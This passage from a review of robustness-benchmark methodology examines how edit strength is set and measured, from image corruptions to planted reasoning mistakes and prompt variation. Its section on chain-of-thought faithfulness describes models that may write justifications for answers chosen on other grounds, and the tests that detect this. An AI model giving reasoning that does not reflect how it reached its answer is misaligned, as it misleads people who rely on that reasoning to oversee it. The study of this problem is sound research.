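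| Statistic check | Vinaykumar and Kamasani | Required a measured property of the images to move in one direction |
| None stated for the exact values | Hendrycks and Dietterich; Gupta; Romanou and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | Published levels or default settings without deriving them |

In their 2024 survey of image-recognition research, Wang and colleagues argued that benchmark designers set perturbation levels arbitrarily, which makes test sets unrepresentative and their results less credible. They added that designers control strength through the editing algorithm's parameters, which have little to do with how much the image changes.

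The charge of arbitrariness applies to most of the benchmarks in the table, including benchmarks published since the survey, although eight benchmarks are too few to represent the whole field. The complaint about parameters is overstated, since larger settings in *AegisBench* changed the images in the intended direction for eight of nine corruptions. The steps were often uneven, so a parameter indicates the order of the levels more reliably than the distance between them.

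### The case for hand-set levels

Setting levels by hand takes little effort. Lambertenghi and colleagues set limits for 32 types of edit by looking at pictures, whereas Dolhasz and colleagues needed 120 people to measure thresholds for one type.

They are also easy to reproduce. Vinaykumar and Kamasani fix every random seed in their software, so anyone with the original photographs can regenerate identical test images. In instructions reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the ImageNet-C maintainers strongly prefer that researchers use the saved image files instead of regenerating the corruptions, to keep evaluation consistent.

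Fixed levels make results comparable over time, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a standard dataset partly to prevent "moving goal posts". ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 percent in their paper. The project's leaderboard lists 53.6 percent for the same architecture trained with two newer methods, DeepAugment and AugMix. If the levels had changed between the two results, it would be unclear how much of the 23-point drop came from the training. However, a fixed level that once separated models may stop doing so as they improve.

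Finally, hand-set levels need not depend on any model. Designers who set strength from a reference model's results build that model's peculiarities into the test. If Chen and colleagues had calibrated motion blur on OpenVLA-OFT, which almost always failed at level 3, they would have had good reason to weaken that level. If they had used TBD-VLA instead, they might have made it stronger.

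## Experiments on edits that are too weak

In a changed-output test, a weak edit can make a model look unresponsive when it was right to keep its answer. Le and colleagues measured how common such edits are in tests of whether a language model's answer depends on its written reasoning.

### Planting mistakes in a model's reasoning

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps don't necessarily explain the answer, since a model can also write a justification for an option it would have picked anyway. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested for this by replacing one step with a mistaken version, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether its final answer changed. If it did, the model was probably using its written reasoning.

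*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) includes a large collection of similar edits. Four small open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets, and GPT-4o mini wrote a mistaken version of each reasoning step. Each edited chain has one mistaken step and keeps the others unchanged, including any later step that states the original conclusion. These edits are probably weaker than those in the 2023 test, where the model wrote new steps after the mistake, so the error could spread.

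### Three ways to measure strength

Le and colleagues audited this collection using their scale from 0 (the reasoning still holds) to 3 (the edited text clearly supports another listed option). They first sampled 96 questions for human rating, six for each pairing of model and dataset. Most single-step edits looked weak, so they widened the range by combining several mistaken steps in some chains and paraphrasing every step in others. They also had GPT-4o mini put a mistake into each question. One annotator rated all 96 reasoning edits and 96 question edits.

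A second annotator rated 18 question edits and 18 reasoning edits. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.86 for question edits and 0.65 for reasoning edits. It was only 0.19 among reasoning edits that the first annotator rated 1 or 2. The second annotator tended to rate these edits one point higher.

Le and colleagues then compared three automatic measures with the first annotator's ratings:

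- **Embedding distance** is larger when the original and edited text are further apart in meaning.
- **Change in surprisal** uses an older language model, GPT-2, to calculate how unexpected each word is given the words before it. The measure is the change in the average.
- **The AI judge**, Gemini 3 Flash, read the question, the original reasoning and the edited text, along with the scale and four rated examples.

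| Measure | Correlation, reasoning edits | Correlation, question edits |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Change in surprisal | −0.28 | 0.07 |
| AI judge | 0.89 | 0.89 |

These correlations cover only 80 questions because the other 16 were used as examples for the judge. The 95 percent confidence interval for the judge's correlation is about 0.83 to 0.93.

The negative result for surprisal comes mainly from the paraphrased chains. These have strength 0 but new words in every step, so they change surprisal more than a single planted mistake does. Without paraphrases in the sample, surprisal might have looked better on reasoning edits. But neither surprisal nor embedding distance tracked the ratings on the question edits, which included no deliberate paraphrases.

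The judge also had an advantage because its input included the question and the answer options, while the other two measures only compared two pieces of text. That advantage is hard to avoid on a scale that defines strength by an edit's effect on the argument.

### Answers that models were right to keep

Le and colleagues next had the judge rate the original single-step edits. In all four datasets, more than half had a strength of 0 or 1. For most of the models, fewer than 10 percent had a strength of 3.

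The bacon example shows what happens when such an edit enters a test. The question asks what happens if bacon stays too long on a hot stove top, and the options are that it will be cooked perfectly, bacteria laden, blackened or raw. The model reasoned in four steps:

1. Bacon is a type of meat that people commonly cook on a stove top.
2. If it stays there too long, it will be overcooked.
3. Overcooking can lead to the growth of bacteria.
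4. Therefore the answer is "bacteria laden".

The test measures only whether the model follows its own steps, so it doesn't matter that this reasoning is poor and "blackened" is the better answer. Suppose the edit changes "meat" to "vegetable" in step 1. Vegetables overcook too, so steps 2 to 4 still hold, and a model that follows them will still answer "bacteria laden". A tester who expects every planted mistake to change the answer would wrongly conclude that the model ignores its reasoning.

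In the version that Le and colleagues rated, a second mistake makes the last step read "(B): it will be cooked perfectly", although option B is "bacteria laden". They gave the two mistakes a combined strength of 1 because the letter B and the earlier steps still support the original answer.

Edits that are too weak can make a test greatly understate a model's consistency. Suppose that out of 100 edits, 60 have a strength of 0 or 1, 30 have a strength of 2 and 10 have a strength of 3. A perfectly consistent model might change its answer on the 40 stronger edits and keep it on the other 60, for a flip rate of 40 percent. A tester who expected every edit to change the answer would score the model as inconsistent on those 60.

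Weak edits can also distort comparisons between models, because each model's own reasoning is edited and the mix of edit strengths can differ. Suppose two models both change their answers on 5 percent of edits at strengths 0 and 1, 30 percent at strength 2 and 70 percent at strength 3. If the first model receives the mix above, its flip rate is 19 percent. If the second receives 75 edits at strengths 0 and 1, 20 at strength 2 and 5 at strength 3, its flip rate is about 13 percent, so it looks less consistent even though both models respond to edits in the same way.

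The finding that more than half of the edits are weak depends on how the judge separates ratings of 1 from ratings of 2, where the two human raters agreed least. Under the guidelines, raters also choose the lower number when in doubt. A judge that rated more like the second annotator would probably find fewer weak edits and more strong ones. The exact share is therefore less reliable than the broader finding that many of the edits are weak.

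### Results at a fixed strength

Once each edit has a rating, a tester can calculate the flip rate separately at each strength. Le and colleagues subtract the rate at strength 0 from the rate at strength 3 to get an overall score, which is 100 for a model that always changes its answer at 3 and never at 0. Here are the scores for two of the four datasets:

| Model | ARC-Challenge, reasoning edits | ARC-Challenge, question edits | Sports, reasoning edits | Sports, question edits |
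|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7 | 53.6 | 96.0 | 12.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.2 | 51.9 | 23.2 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5 | 63.3 | 36.1 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.7 | 68.5 | 47.2 | 60.9 |

Flip rates generally rose with strength, which is some evidence that the scale measures something real. But the type of edit also mattered. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama 3 8B changed its answer on 29 percent of strength-3 reasoning edits and 84 percent of strength-3 question edits. It had the lowest overall score of the four models for reasoning edits and the highest for question edits. Le and colleagues conclude that testers should compare models only on the same type of edit.

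At strength 0, models rarely changed their answers after reasoning edits, but they often changed them after more than 20 percent of question edits. One question compared the mass of one litre of feathers with that of one litre of iron nails, and the edit increased the nails to two litres. The feathers are still lighter, but the model switched to saying that they are heavier.

When a model keeps its answer after an edit, the result is harder to interpret. One model reasoned that a red giant star has used up its hydrogen and become cooler, and chose the option saying that such stars burn at a cooler temperature. A strength-3 edit changed the reasoning so that the star had gained hydrogen and become hotter, but the model kept its answer. It may have ignored the edited text, or it may have relied instead on the correct fact from training. Tutek and colleagues object to text edits in general because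 removing information from the text doesn't remove it from the model, which can still supply it from memory.

Their own method erases a step's content from the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Even then, they don't treat an unchanged answer as proof that the written reasoning was false, because the model may have had another valid way to reach the answer, so they regard their score as a lower bound. The same caution applies to planted mistakes, where a changed answer is much more informative than an unchanged one.

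The scores at strength 3 are also based on few edits. The sampled questions averaged about 4.7 reasoning steps, so 230 questions give roughly 1,100 single-step edits per model and dataset. If 5 percent of those edits are strong, there are only about 55 of them, and a flip rate near 50 percent would have a standard error of almost 7 percentage points.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that the judge sometimes rates a 2 as a 3. This matters because strong edits are scarce. If 1,000 edits include 300 true 2s and 50 true 3s, and the judge rates a tenth of the 2s as 3s, then 30 of the 80 edits it rates as 3s are really 2s. Le and colleagues chose a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the edits so that no model would grade its own work, but they used only one judge. A second one would have shown how much the results depend on the choice of judge.

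### Telling a weak effect from the noise floor

Even an edit that ought to affect a model's output may have an effect too small to stand out from the noise floor. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, proposed a test for this called distribution-based perturbation analysis. They revised it in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025). The revised version has four steps:

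1. Sample k outputs from the original prompt and k from the edited prompt.
2. Turn each output into an embedding and measure how similar the embeddings are. Similarities between pairs of unedited outputs form the null distribution, which shows how much the outputs vary without an edit. Similarities between unedited and edited outputs form a second distribution. With k = 20, there are 190 similarities in the first and 400 in the second.
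3. Calculate how much the two distributions differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if they are identical. Call the result T.
4. Mix all 2k outputs together, split them at random into two groups of k, and calculate the divergence again. Do this B times and count how often the result is at least as large as T. The p-value is (1 + count) / (1 + B).

If the edit has no effect, the "edited" labels are arbitrary, so T should look like a typical result from the random splits. If only 9 of 999 splits reach T, the p-value is 0.01, and the edit has probably changed the outputs.

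Step 4 shuffles the outputs. The 2024 paper described it as shuffling the similarity scores, but each output contributes to many scores, so the scores are correlated and shuffling them can give misleading p-values.

Rauba and colleagues tested the method by adding an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" to a medical question. They expected non-medical roles to change the answers, but not medical ones. With GPT-4, the divergence T was between 0.20 and 0.25 for the four medical roles, and none of these results was significant. The result for the comedian (0.32) was significant, but those for a child (0.27) and a robot from the future (0.15) were not. In this experiment, random sampling alone could produce a divergence of 0.2.

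In the 2024 paper's tests of paraphrased questions, 5 percent of paraphrases had a significant effect on GPT-3.5, compared with 15 percent on GPT-4 and 25 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. At the 5 percent significance level, about 5 percent of edits with no real effect will appear significant by chance, so the GPT-3.5 result is no higher than chance alone would produce.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that an edit did nothing. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the role experiment with four embedding models, "Act as a doctor" had no significant effect with one model and a highly significant effect with the other three. In those three, T was between 0.03 and 0.07 for the doctor role and between 0.35 and 0.48 for the child role, so the doctor role's effect was detectable but small. A tester therefore needs to check both the p-value and T, and to compare T values only within one embedding model.

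A one-line instruction that noticeably changes a short question may be a very weak edit to a long document. In prompts of 800 or 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect, although several did in shorter prompts.

### Flips that cancel out

Accuracy can miss an effect even without random sampling because newly right answers offset newly wrong ones, as *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) explains.

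Tran tested one of the edits in the *perturber* library, which swaps easily confused words, such as "their" for "there" or "of" for "off". On the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge, the edit lowered accuracy by 0.85 points on average, or about 10 questions, but it changed around fifty answers on each model. If all fifty moved between right and wrong, about 30 right answers became wrong and 20 wrong answers became right.

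For a model with that pattern, the standard error of the accuracy drop is about 0.6 points, so the drop alone would not be convincing evidence of an effect. The flips are stronger evidence because the models ranked the answer options by probability instead of generating text at random, so they should give the same answer if asked the unedited question again. Almost all of the fifty flips are therefore due to the edit. In one of them, changing "of" to "off" in a question about which option is not a form of precipitation switched the answer from wind to snow. The figures are a preview of a larger study, and Tran lists only twelve individual flips, chosen as examples.

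Newer and larger models show the same pattern. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put meaningless strings of letters in front of benchmark questions. The added text was long, usually 10,000 tokens, but gave the models no reason to change their answers. The researchers asked the models each question 20 times with the added text and 20 times without it, then calculated the change in accuracy for each question. They measured instability as the average absolute change.

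This measure has a noise floor of its own. A model that answers a question correctly half the time will show an average change of about 12.5 points between two sets of 20 attempts, even if nobody edits anything. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues drew both sets at random from the unedited attempts, calculated the instability that resulted, and subtracted it from the measured value. They corrected the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions in the same way. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the results with reasoning turned off were:

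| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability (points) | Loss in the worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.20 would seem unaffected if judged by accuracy alone. Letting models reason first reduced the instability but didn't remove it. The affected questions differed between models (the average correlation was 0.00), so a designer can't collect one set of sensitive questions and use it for every model.

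Some edits are at the noise floor once the comparison is fair. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 tasks that required calls to software tools. They ran the same prompts repeatedly and tried four harmless changes, such as removing extra spaces or adding a line telling the model to use its tools. They report that changing the wording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning the same prompt.

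That ratio compares two different things: the variation in the overall score between reruns, and the variation in individual task results between wordings. Their appendix also gives the variation in individual results between reruns. Since each task is either passed or failed, squaring these standard deviations gives roughly the share of tasks whose result changed:

| Model | Same wording, run twice | Two different wordings |
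|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The wording clearly affected the smallest model and probably affected Gemini, but for Llama 3.3 70B it made no more difference than running the same prompt again. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions, where reordering the options changed a closed model's answer about as often as asking again with the same order.

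### Weak edits as a test of everyday stability

People who use language models make typos, leave double spaces and paste in irrelevant text. Someone choosing a model to answer patients' questions would want to know whether such things change its advice. That requires a same-output test with weak edits, since stronger edits can't show this. Le and colleagues' strength-0 question edits revealed flip rates above 20 percent, though they would be useless for showing that a model ignores its reasoning.

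Everyday edits can also lower accuracy. Romanou and colleagues found that meaning-preserving edits reduced performance on common benchmarks by up to about 21 percent and could account for up to half of the variation in scores. According to Tran's summary of their work, a single edit reversed the ranking of two models in 63 percent of cases.

A test like this needs a different design from one that ranks models by accuracy drop, which requires very large test sets when edits are weak. The designer can instead count the flips and compare them with the number that occur when the same model answers the unedited questions twice. Designers who normally drop corruptions that leave average accuracy unchanged would have to keep them here, or they would lose edits like Tran's confusable words.

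Weak edits can affect different questions from strong ones, so a designer also cannot test only strong edits. Zhang and colleagues found that as few as 10 tokens of meaningless text made answers less stable. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000.

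## Experiments on edits that are too strong

An edit can be too strong in several ways, and each needs its own check. It can remove or change the correct answer, which a designer can detect by inspecting the edited items. It can make a model give the same few answers to every question, which the designer can detect by counting that model's answers across the test. It can also bring all models down to the same score, which the designer can detect by comparing models.

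### Edits that remove or change the answer

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited each of 50 LeetCode programming problems up to ten times in a row. After every edit, they asked models for a Python program and ran it on the original problem's tests. One series of edits deleted 10 percent of the remaining text each time. Another swapped a single important word, such as "max" for "min". A third replaced an ordinary word with an obscure technical one.

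The original program is usually still correct after a few deletions, because the remaining text still describes the original problem, but it is usually wrong after "max" is swapped for "min".

The deletions had surprisingly little effect on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three passed the tests about 85 percent of the time and stayed at 80 percent or more through all ten steps, close to their results on the unedited problems. Each step removed a tenth of the remaining text, so after ten steps the prompts had lost about 65 percent of their text, not the 90 percent that Ismailov and Asanova report.

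Much of the robustness came from the function name, which can describe the whole task and remained after the deletions. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced it with the neutral word "solved", the pass rate fell to about 65 percent. Even then, each of the first seven deletions lowered it by only 1 to 4 points, and the steep drop came near the end.

The edit strength at which a model stops solving a problem therefore depends on its training data. LeetCode problems are public, and a model trained on one can fill in the missing text. At some step the remaining words fit several different problems, and the original program is then only a guess, even if it passes every test. The study doesn't identify that step. It also required the models to return code, which ruled out the clarifying question a careful programmer would ask.

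After words were swapped, programs passed the old tests 46 percent of the time when the function name was intact and 34 percent when it was hidden. Most of those passes are probably errors, because the task had changed. The failures are harder to interpret, since a correct program for the new task and a broken program both fail the old tests. Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the swaps, was told to write questions that the old solution would fail, but Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some new questions may have been compatible with the old tests.

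Replacing a technical word can make the right answer unclear. In one problem, the task is to count the segments in a string, where a segment is a run of non-space characters. The edits changed "characters" to "glyphs", then "graphemes", "phonemes" and "morphemes". All the models kept splitting the text at spaces. That is sensible for "glyphs" but doubtful for "phonemes", which are units of sound. It is not obvious what a correct program would do instead.

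A designer who uses strong text edits therefore needs a new set of tests for each edited problem, or at least someone to check whether the remaining text still determines one answer.

### Measuring answer collapse over a test set

A model can also stop answering the question while the answer key remains valid. Rehman and Shafique included a measure of this in *BRUCE*, which covers seven image-and-text models and three sets of chemistry and mathematics questions. They blurred, rotated and cropped the images and lowered their contrast, at four strengths each. For each condition, they calculated the normalised entropy H of a model's answers over the whole test set and defined entropy collapse as

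D = 1 − H(edited) / H(clean)

If heavy blur pushes most of a model's answers onto one option and H falls from 0.92 to 0.42, D is 0.54. If the blur instead makes the model guess evenly, H rises to 1 and D is −0.08, although the model has lost just as much of the evidence. D therefore detects a model that falls back on one option but not one that guesses.

How a designer treats negative values of D also affects the score. In their main score, Rehman and Shafique average D with three other terms: the relative loss of accuracy, the change in how well confidence matches correctness, and a weighted rate of new failures. They leave negative values of D as they are, so a model gets a slightly better robustness score when its answers become more scattered. In a second score, for images cropped from one side, they set negative values to zero, which removes this reward but also hides every case in which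 entropy rose.

The results table lists only combined scores, so it doesn't show which models' answers collapsed. The scores for LLaVA-NeXT, an open-weight model, are suspicious. It scored 39.36 percent on one chemistry set with clean images and averaged exactly the same with edited ones. On the mathematics set, both figures were 32.41 percent. A model that ignored the images, or always chose the same letter, would produce this pattern. Publishing how many times each model chose each option would show which models' answers collapsed.

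### The breaking threshold

A collapse measure needs a cut-off to limit perturbation strength. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) propose a cut-off based on the simplest strategy that ignores the image, which is to always name the most common class. Their breaking threshold is the first strength at which the share of confident correct answers is no higher than that strategy's accuracy.

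Hao and Floresca tested MedGemma, a medical model from Google, on retina photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, photographs of skin lesions, and yes/no questions about radiology images. The model could also abstain. They counted an answer as confident if the entropy of the model's probabilities for the answer options was below 0.30 nats. They kept only images on which MedGemma was initially correct and confident, and sampled up to 64 per class. Then they applied 15 levels of noise and 15 of blur to each image, from 0 (unedited) to 14 (completely black).

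| Images and edit | Score for naming the commonest class | Breaking threshold | Confident and correct there | Correct at any confidence | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, noise | 25% | Level 4 | 9.8% | 27.0% | 35.2% |
| Retina, blur | 25% | Level 7 | 4.7% | 7.4% | 84.0% |
| Skin, noise | 18.5% | Level 3 | 14.5% | 36.4% | 0% |
| Skin, blur | 18.5% | Level 5 | 16.2% | 35.0% | 0% |
| Radiology, noise | 50% | Level 8 | 40.6% | 67.2% | 15.6% |
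| Radiology, blur | 50% | Level 7 | 48.4% | 67.2% | 13.3% |

The comparison favors the constant strategy, which gets credit for every correct answer, while MedGemma gets credit only for confident ones. At the threshold for noisy skin images, the model was still right about twice as often as the constant strategy. When Hao and Floresca counted all correct answers, that threshold rose from level 3 to level 10, and the threshold for blurred skin images rose from 5 to 8. The published thresholds therefore show where the model loses confidence, which can happen well before the image stops being useful.

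Abstentions lower a model's accuracy just as wrong answers do, so a designer should report the two separately. On retina images blurred at level 7, MedGemma declined to answer 84 percent of the time, which may be the best response to a photograph it can't read.

The thresholds are fairly stable across different samples of images. When Hao and Floresca resampled the images 2,000 times, each threshold stayed within one level of the published value in at least 99.4 percent of resamples. The thresholds are less stable when the test's format changes. Rotating the order of the answer options moved the threshold for noisy radiology images from 8 to 12, and editing the images after resizing them instead of before moved thresholds by one or two levels.

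### What the collapsed answers look like

When the images were completely black, MedGemma gave the answer actinic keratosis for all 346 skin lesions and abstained on all 256 retina images. The experiment's design guarantees this apparent answer collapse. Every skin question has the same wording, so all 346 inputs are identical when the image is black. Hao and Floresca also used a deterministic method to read off the answers, so identical inputs had to produce the same answer.

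The results at lower strengths are more informative because the inputs still differ from one another. At the breaking threshold for noise, MedGemma misclassified 220 skin images, labelling 109 of them actinic keratosis and 60 benign keratosis. At the threshold for blur, it misclassified 225, labelling 115 benign keratosis and 86 actinic keratosis. The wrong answers were already concentrated in a few classes, and the most common one depended on the type of edit.

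MedGemma's abstentions also depended on the order of the options. When the options were reversed, it no longer abstained on any of the black retina images. On 120 unedited radiology questions, it answered "no" 65.8 percent of the time in the original order and "yes" 77.5 percent of the time in the reversed order. If a model keeps giving one answer, a designer should therefore rerun the test with the options shuffled before concluding that the edit is the cause.

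Some models collapse even on unedited images. Hao and Floresca also tried LLaVA-Med, another medical model, which gave the same letter for every item in five of six combinations of dataset and option order. A third model, Ovis, abstained on every retina image. Neither had enough confident correct answers for the main experiment. In *BRUCE*, the entropy ratio would be undefined for a model that gave the same answer for every clean image, because H(clean) would be zero.

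### Generic answers to open-ended requests

A model that recommends films can fall back on famous ones, much as a model answering multiple-choice questions can fall back on option A. In *PARSE*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, Lacalamita (2026) looked for this by adding typing errors to 200 requests. In one request, a user called Lorenzo says he is excited and wants something "raw" to watch with friends, not "over-marketed fluff". Three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek 7B, each returned ten titles per request. Lacalamita measured each film's popularity by the number of people who had rated it on IMDb.

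The errors made the recommendations more popular. Here are the increases in the typical number of ratings for the two edits with the largest effects:

| Edit | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced spaces | 16% | 88% | 394% |
| Letters shuffled inside words | 18% | 55% | 175% |

Every statistically significant change in popularity went in the same direction. Lacalamita also sent each unedited request ten times to measure the usual variation between runs. Llama's shift with misplaced spaces was about 30 times that variation, and GPT-4o-mini's was about 2.5 times. Llama's lists also contained more action films and fewer dramas.

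Lacalamita's explanation is that when a model can't understand a request, it recommends what it would suggest to almost anyone. The shift toward popular items supports this, because random confusion would make some lists more obscure. But popular lists can still differ from one another, and the thesis doesn't measure whether different users received more similar lists. It does measure the overlap between lists from repeated runs of one request. Calculating the same overlap between different users' lists, with and without typing errors, would directly test whether the errors make those lists more alike.

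The thesis also concludes that the amount of change to a request predicts the size of the shift, but its results only partly support this. Misplaced spaces had a larger effect than shuffling on Llama and DeepSeek, even though they affected about 15 percent of the words and shuffling affected every word of at least four letters. Lacalamita tested each kind of error at only one strength, so there is no strength-response curve. All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the effect was by far the weakest in GPT-4o-mini.

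### Strong edits that raise entropy

Strong edits often make answers less varied across test items, but they can increase the uncertainty about a single item.

As the blur grew, MedGemma's confidence first fell, then rose again as it switched to a default answer. All the chosen images started with an entropy below 0.30 nats. At the breaking threshold for blurred skin images, the median entropy of wrong answers was 0.59 nats, and only 26 percent of them were confident. Over all levels from the threshold up to 13, the median was 0.10 nats and 79 percent were confident. A designer who tested only a moderate and an extreme level might find low entropy at one and high entropy at the other, or nearly the same value at both, depending on where the levels fell.

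A larger experiment found a small average increase in entropy. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced Bench-C, a set of 849 multiple-choice questions about images, in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. They tested 13 models on 19 types of corruption at five levels and compared each model's option probabilities before and after corruption. The entropy of those probabilities rose in 52 percent of the comparisons and fell in 36 percent. The averages they published for different groups of answers imply an overall rise of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

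The groups were as follows:

| Before and after the edit | Share of comparisons | Average change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 39.9% | +0.029 |
| Right, then wrong | 12.0% | +0.106 |
| Wrong, then right | 4.8% | +0.012 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 43.2% | +0.012 |

The edits turned 23 percent of the right answers wrong and 10 percent of the wrong answers right. Sui and colleagues found that stronger corruption damaged originally right answers more and, on their reliability score, also improved originally wrong ones more. They interpret the improvement as instability rather than better use of the image.

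Guessing alone would produce much the same pattern. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and a severe edit makes it guess uniformly at random. On average, it keeps 15 of its 60 right answers and gains 10 of the 40 it had wrong. Its overall accuracy drops from 60 to 25 percent, while its accuracy on the questions it originally got wrong rises from 0 to 25 percent. The more severe the edit, the closer a model gets to random guessing. Some of the measured improvement may not come from new right answers, because the reliability score also rises when a model becomes less confident in a wrong answer.

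Sui and colleagues built Bench-C from a pool of 4,000 questions. They kept those on which three small models tended to change their answers under corruption, and also favored varied subject matter. Both kinds of flip are therefore probably more common in Bench-C than in the original pool, and the Bench-C shares don't describe typical image questions.

Even the variety across items can increase. Hao and Floresca give enough counts to calculate the normalised answer entropy for their unedited and completely black images:

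| MedGemma's answers | Unedited images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.85 | 0 |
| Retina photographs | 0.77 | 0 |
| Radiology, abstaining counted as an answer | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Radiology, abstentions left out | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The radiology questions are worded differently, so MedGemma could still vary its answers without an image. It answered "no" 81 times and "yes" 32 times, and abstained 15 times. These answers are more varied than an even split between "yes" and "no" if abstentions count as a third answer, and less varied if they are excluded. Either way, the entropy is high even though the answers contain no information from the image.

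### Choosing a strength when varied outputs are the aim

Some methods edit inputs to make a model's outputs vary. For these methods, an edit is too strong when the resulting variation is no longer meaningful.

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) detects wrong answers by measuring how much a model's answers vary when noise is added to the image. Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty, but only if its answers differ. In the paper's example, a model shown a bag wrongly answers "pouch" every time. After the researchers add noise to the image, it answers "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". The method makes ten noisy copies of an image, samples one answer for each, groups answers with the same meaning, and calculates how far apart the groups are.

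Ta and colleagues found that mild noise made models' answers vary more across repeated samples. They used misleading images on which a model was wrong but had a confident internal representation of the picture. Noise raised the entropy of the sampled answers by 0.08 to 0.16 in all four combinations of model and dataset, and the increase was statistically significant in three.

Ta and colleagues use a single noise level, with a standard deviation of 20. If brightness is on the usual scale from 0 to 255, that is about 8 percent of the range, close to the second of the five noise levels that YAMLE lists for small images. An earlier method, VL-Uncertainty, raises the noise step by step. Ta and colleagues object that strong noise turns the image into a different one, so varied answers would reflect the new image and not uncertainty about the original. Averaging over several levels would also give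 answers to the strongest edits as much weight as answers to the mildest.

They measured error detection by how often a randomly chosen wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. On everyday questions about photographs, adding noise improved an existing entropy measure from 0.70 to 0.76 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.73 to 0.78 for Gemma 3. Their full method scored 0.78 for both models, while VL-Uncertainty scored 0.76 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.72 for Gemma 3. The comparison with VL-Uncertainty is weak evidence for using one small noise level, because VL-Uncertainty also rewords the question and combines the answers differently.

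Rewording a question was a much stronger edit than adding noise to the image. In an embedding model that represents images and text together, rewording moved the question 0.056 from the original on average, compared with 0.012 for image noise. When Ta and colleagues combined the two edits, the answers tended to group by wording rather than by image. A designer who mixes two types of edit can therefore measure only the effect of the stronger one.

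*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aims to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, and varies the prompt because identical prompts tend to produce similar attempts. Suppose one prompt fails 90 percent of the time on half of the problems and 50 percent of the time on the rest, and another prompt does the reverse. Ten attempts with either prompt leave about 17 percent of the problems unsolved on average. Five attempts with each leave about 2 percent, although neither prompt is better overall.

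Their theorem describes the trade-off. As the number of attempts N increases, varied prompts reduce the failures that more attempts can fix by a factor of at least 1 + C, where C grows in proportion to

μ²N / (1 + ε)

μ measures how much the chance of failure differs between edited prompts, and ε is how much worse an edited prompt can be than the original. Very weak edits leave μ near zero. Strong edits may increase μ, but they also increase ε if they distract the model from the problem.

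Wang and colleagues added five kinds of text to mathematics and programming problems for GPT-4o-mini: unrelated ideas (such as flavours for baking), loosely related ideas, ideas for solving the problem, a rewording of the problem, and an exact copy of it. Performance was best with the ideas for solving the problem and declined as the added text became either less related to the problem or closer to a copy of it. Unrelated ideas and exact copies did not improve performance and sometimes reduced it.

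Another of their experiments measured the variety directly. On a set of short programming tasks, they generated 100 solutions per task and compared the solutions' wording:

| Added text | Tasks solved at least once | Similarity of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 0.215 |
| Grammatical nonsense | 81.6% | 0.217 |
| A role, such as "mentor" | 82.6% | 0.206 |
| Problem-solving instructions | 89.9% | 0.163 |

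The nonsense changed the prompt a good deal but didn't make the solutions more varied. The instructions made them more varied and also helped to solve more tasks. That doesn't prove the variety was responsible, since instructions and relevant ideas may help by giving useful hints. Varied attempts also help only if there is a way to recognise a correct one. Wang and colleagues show that the benefit can disappear when a majority vote decides the final answer, because the vote discards a correct answer that only a few attempts reached.

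### When all models fail alike

An edit can be useless for comparing models even if each model still gives varied answers. In Bench-C, the 13 models' accuracy ranged from 35.2 to 66.7 percent on clean images, a spread of 31.5 points. Averaged over all the corrupted images, it ranged from 31.1 to 55.2 percent, a spread of 24.1. Qwen2.5-VL scored highest in both cases and lost the most, 11.5 points, while Emu3-Chat scored lowest in both and lost only 4.1. The spread narrowed mainly because the better models had more accuracy to lose. At these strengths the models were still far from all having the same low score, but large enough adversarial attacks defeat every undefended model.

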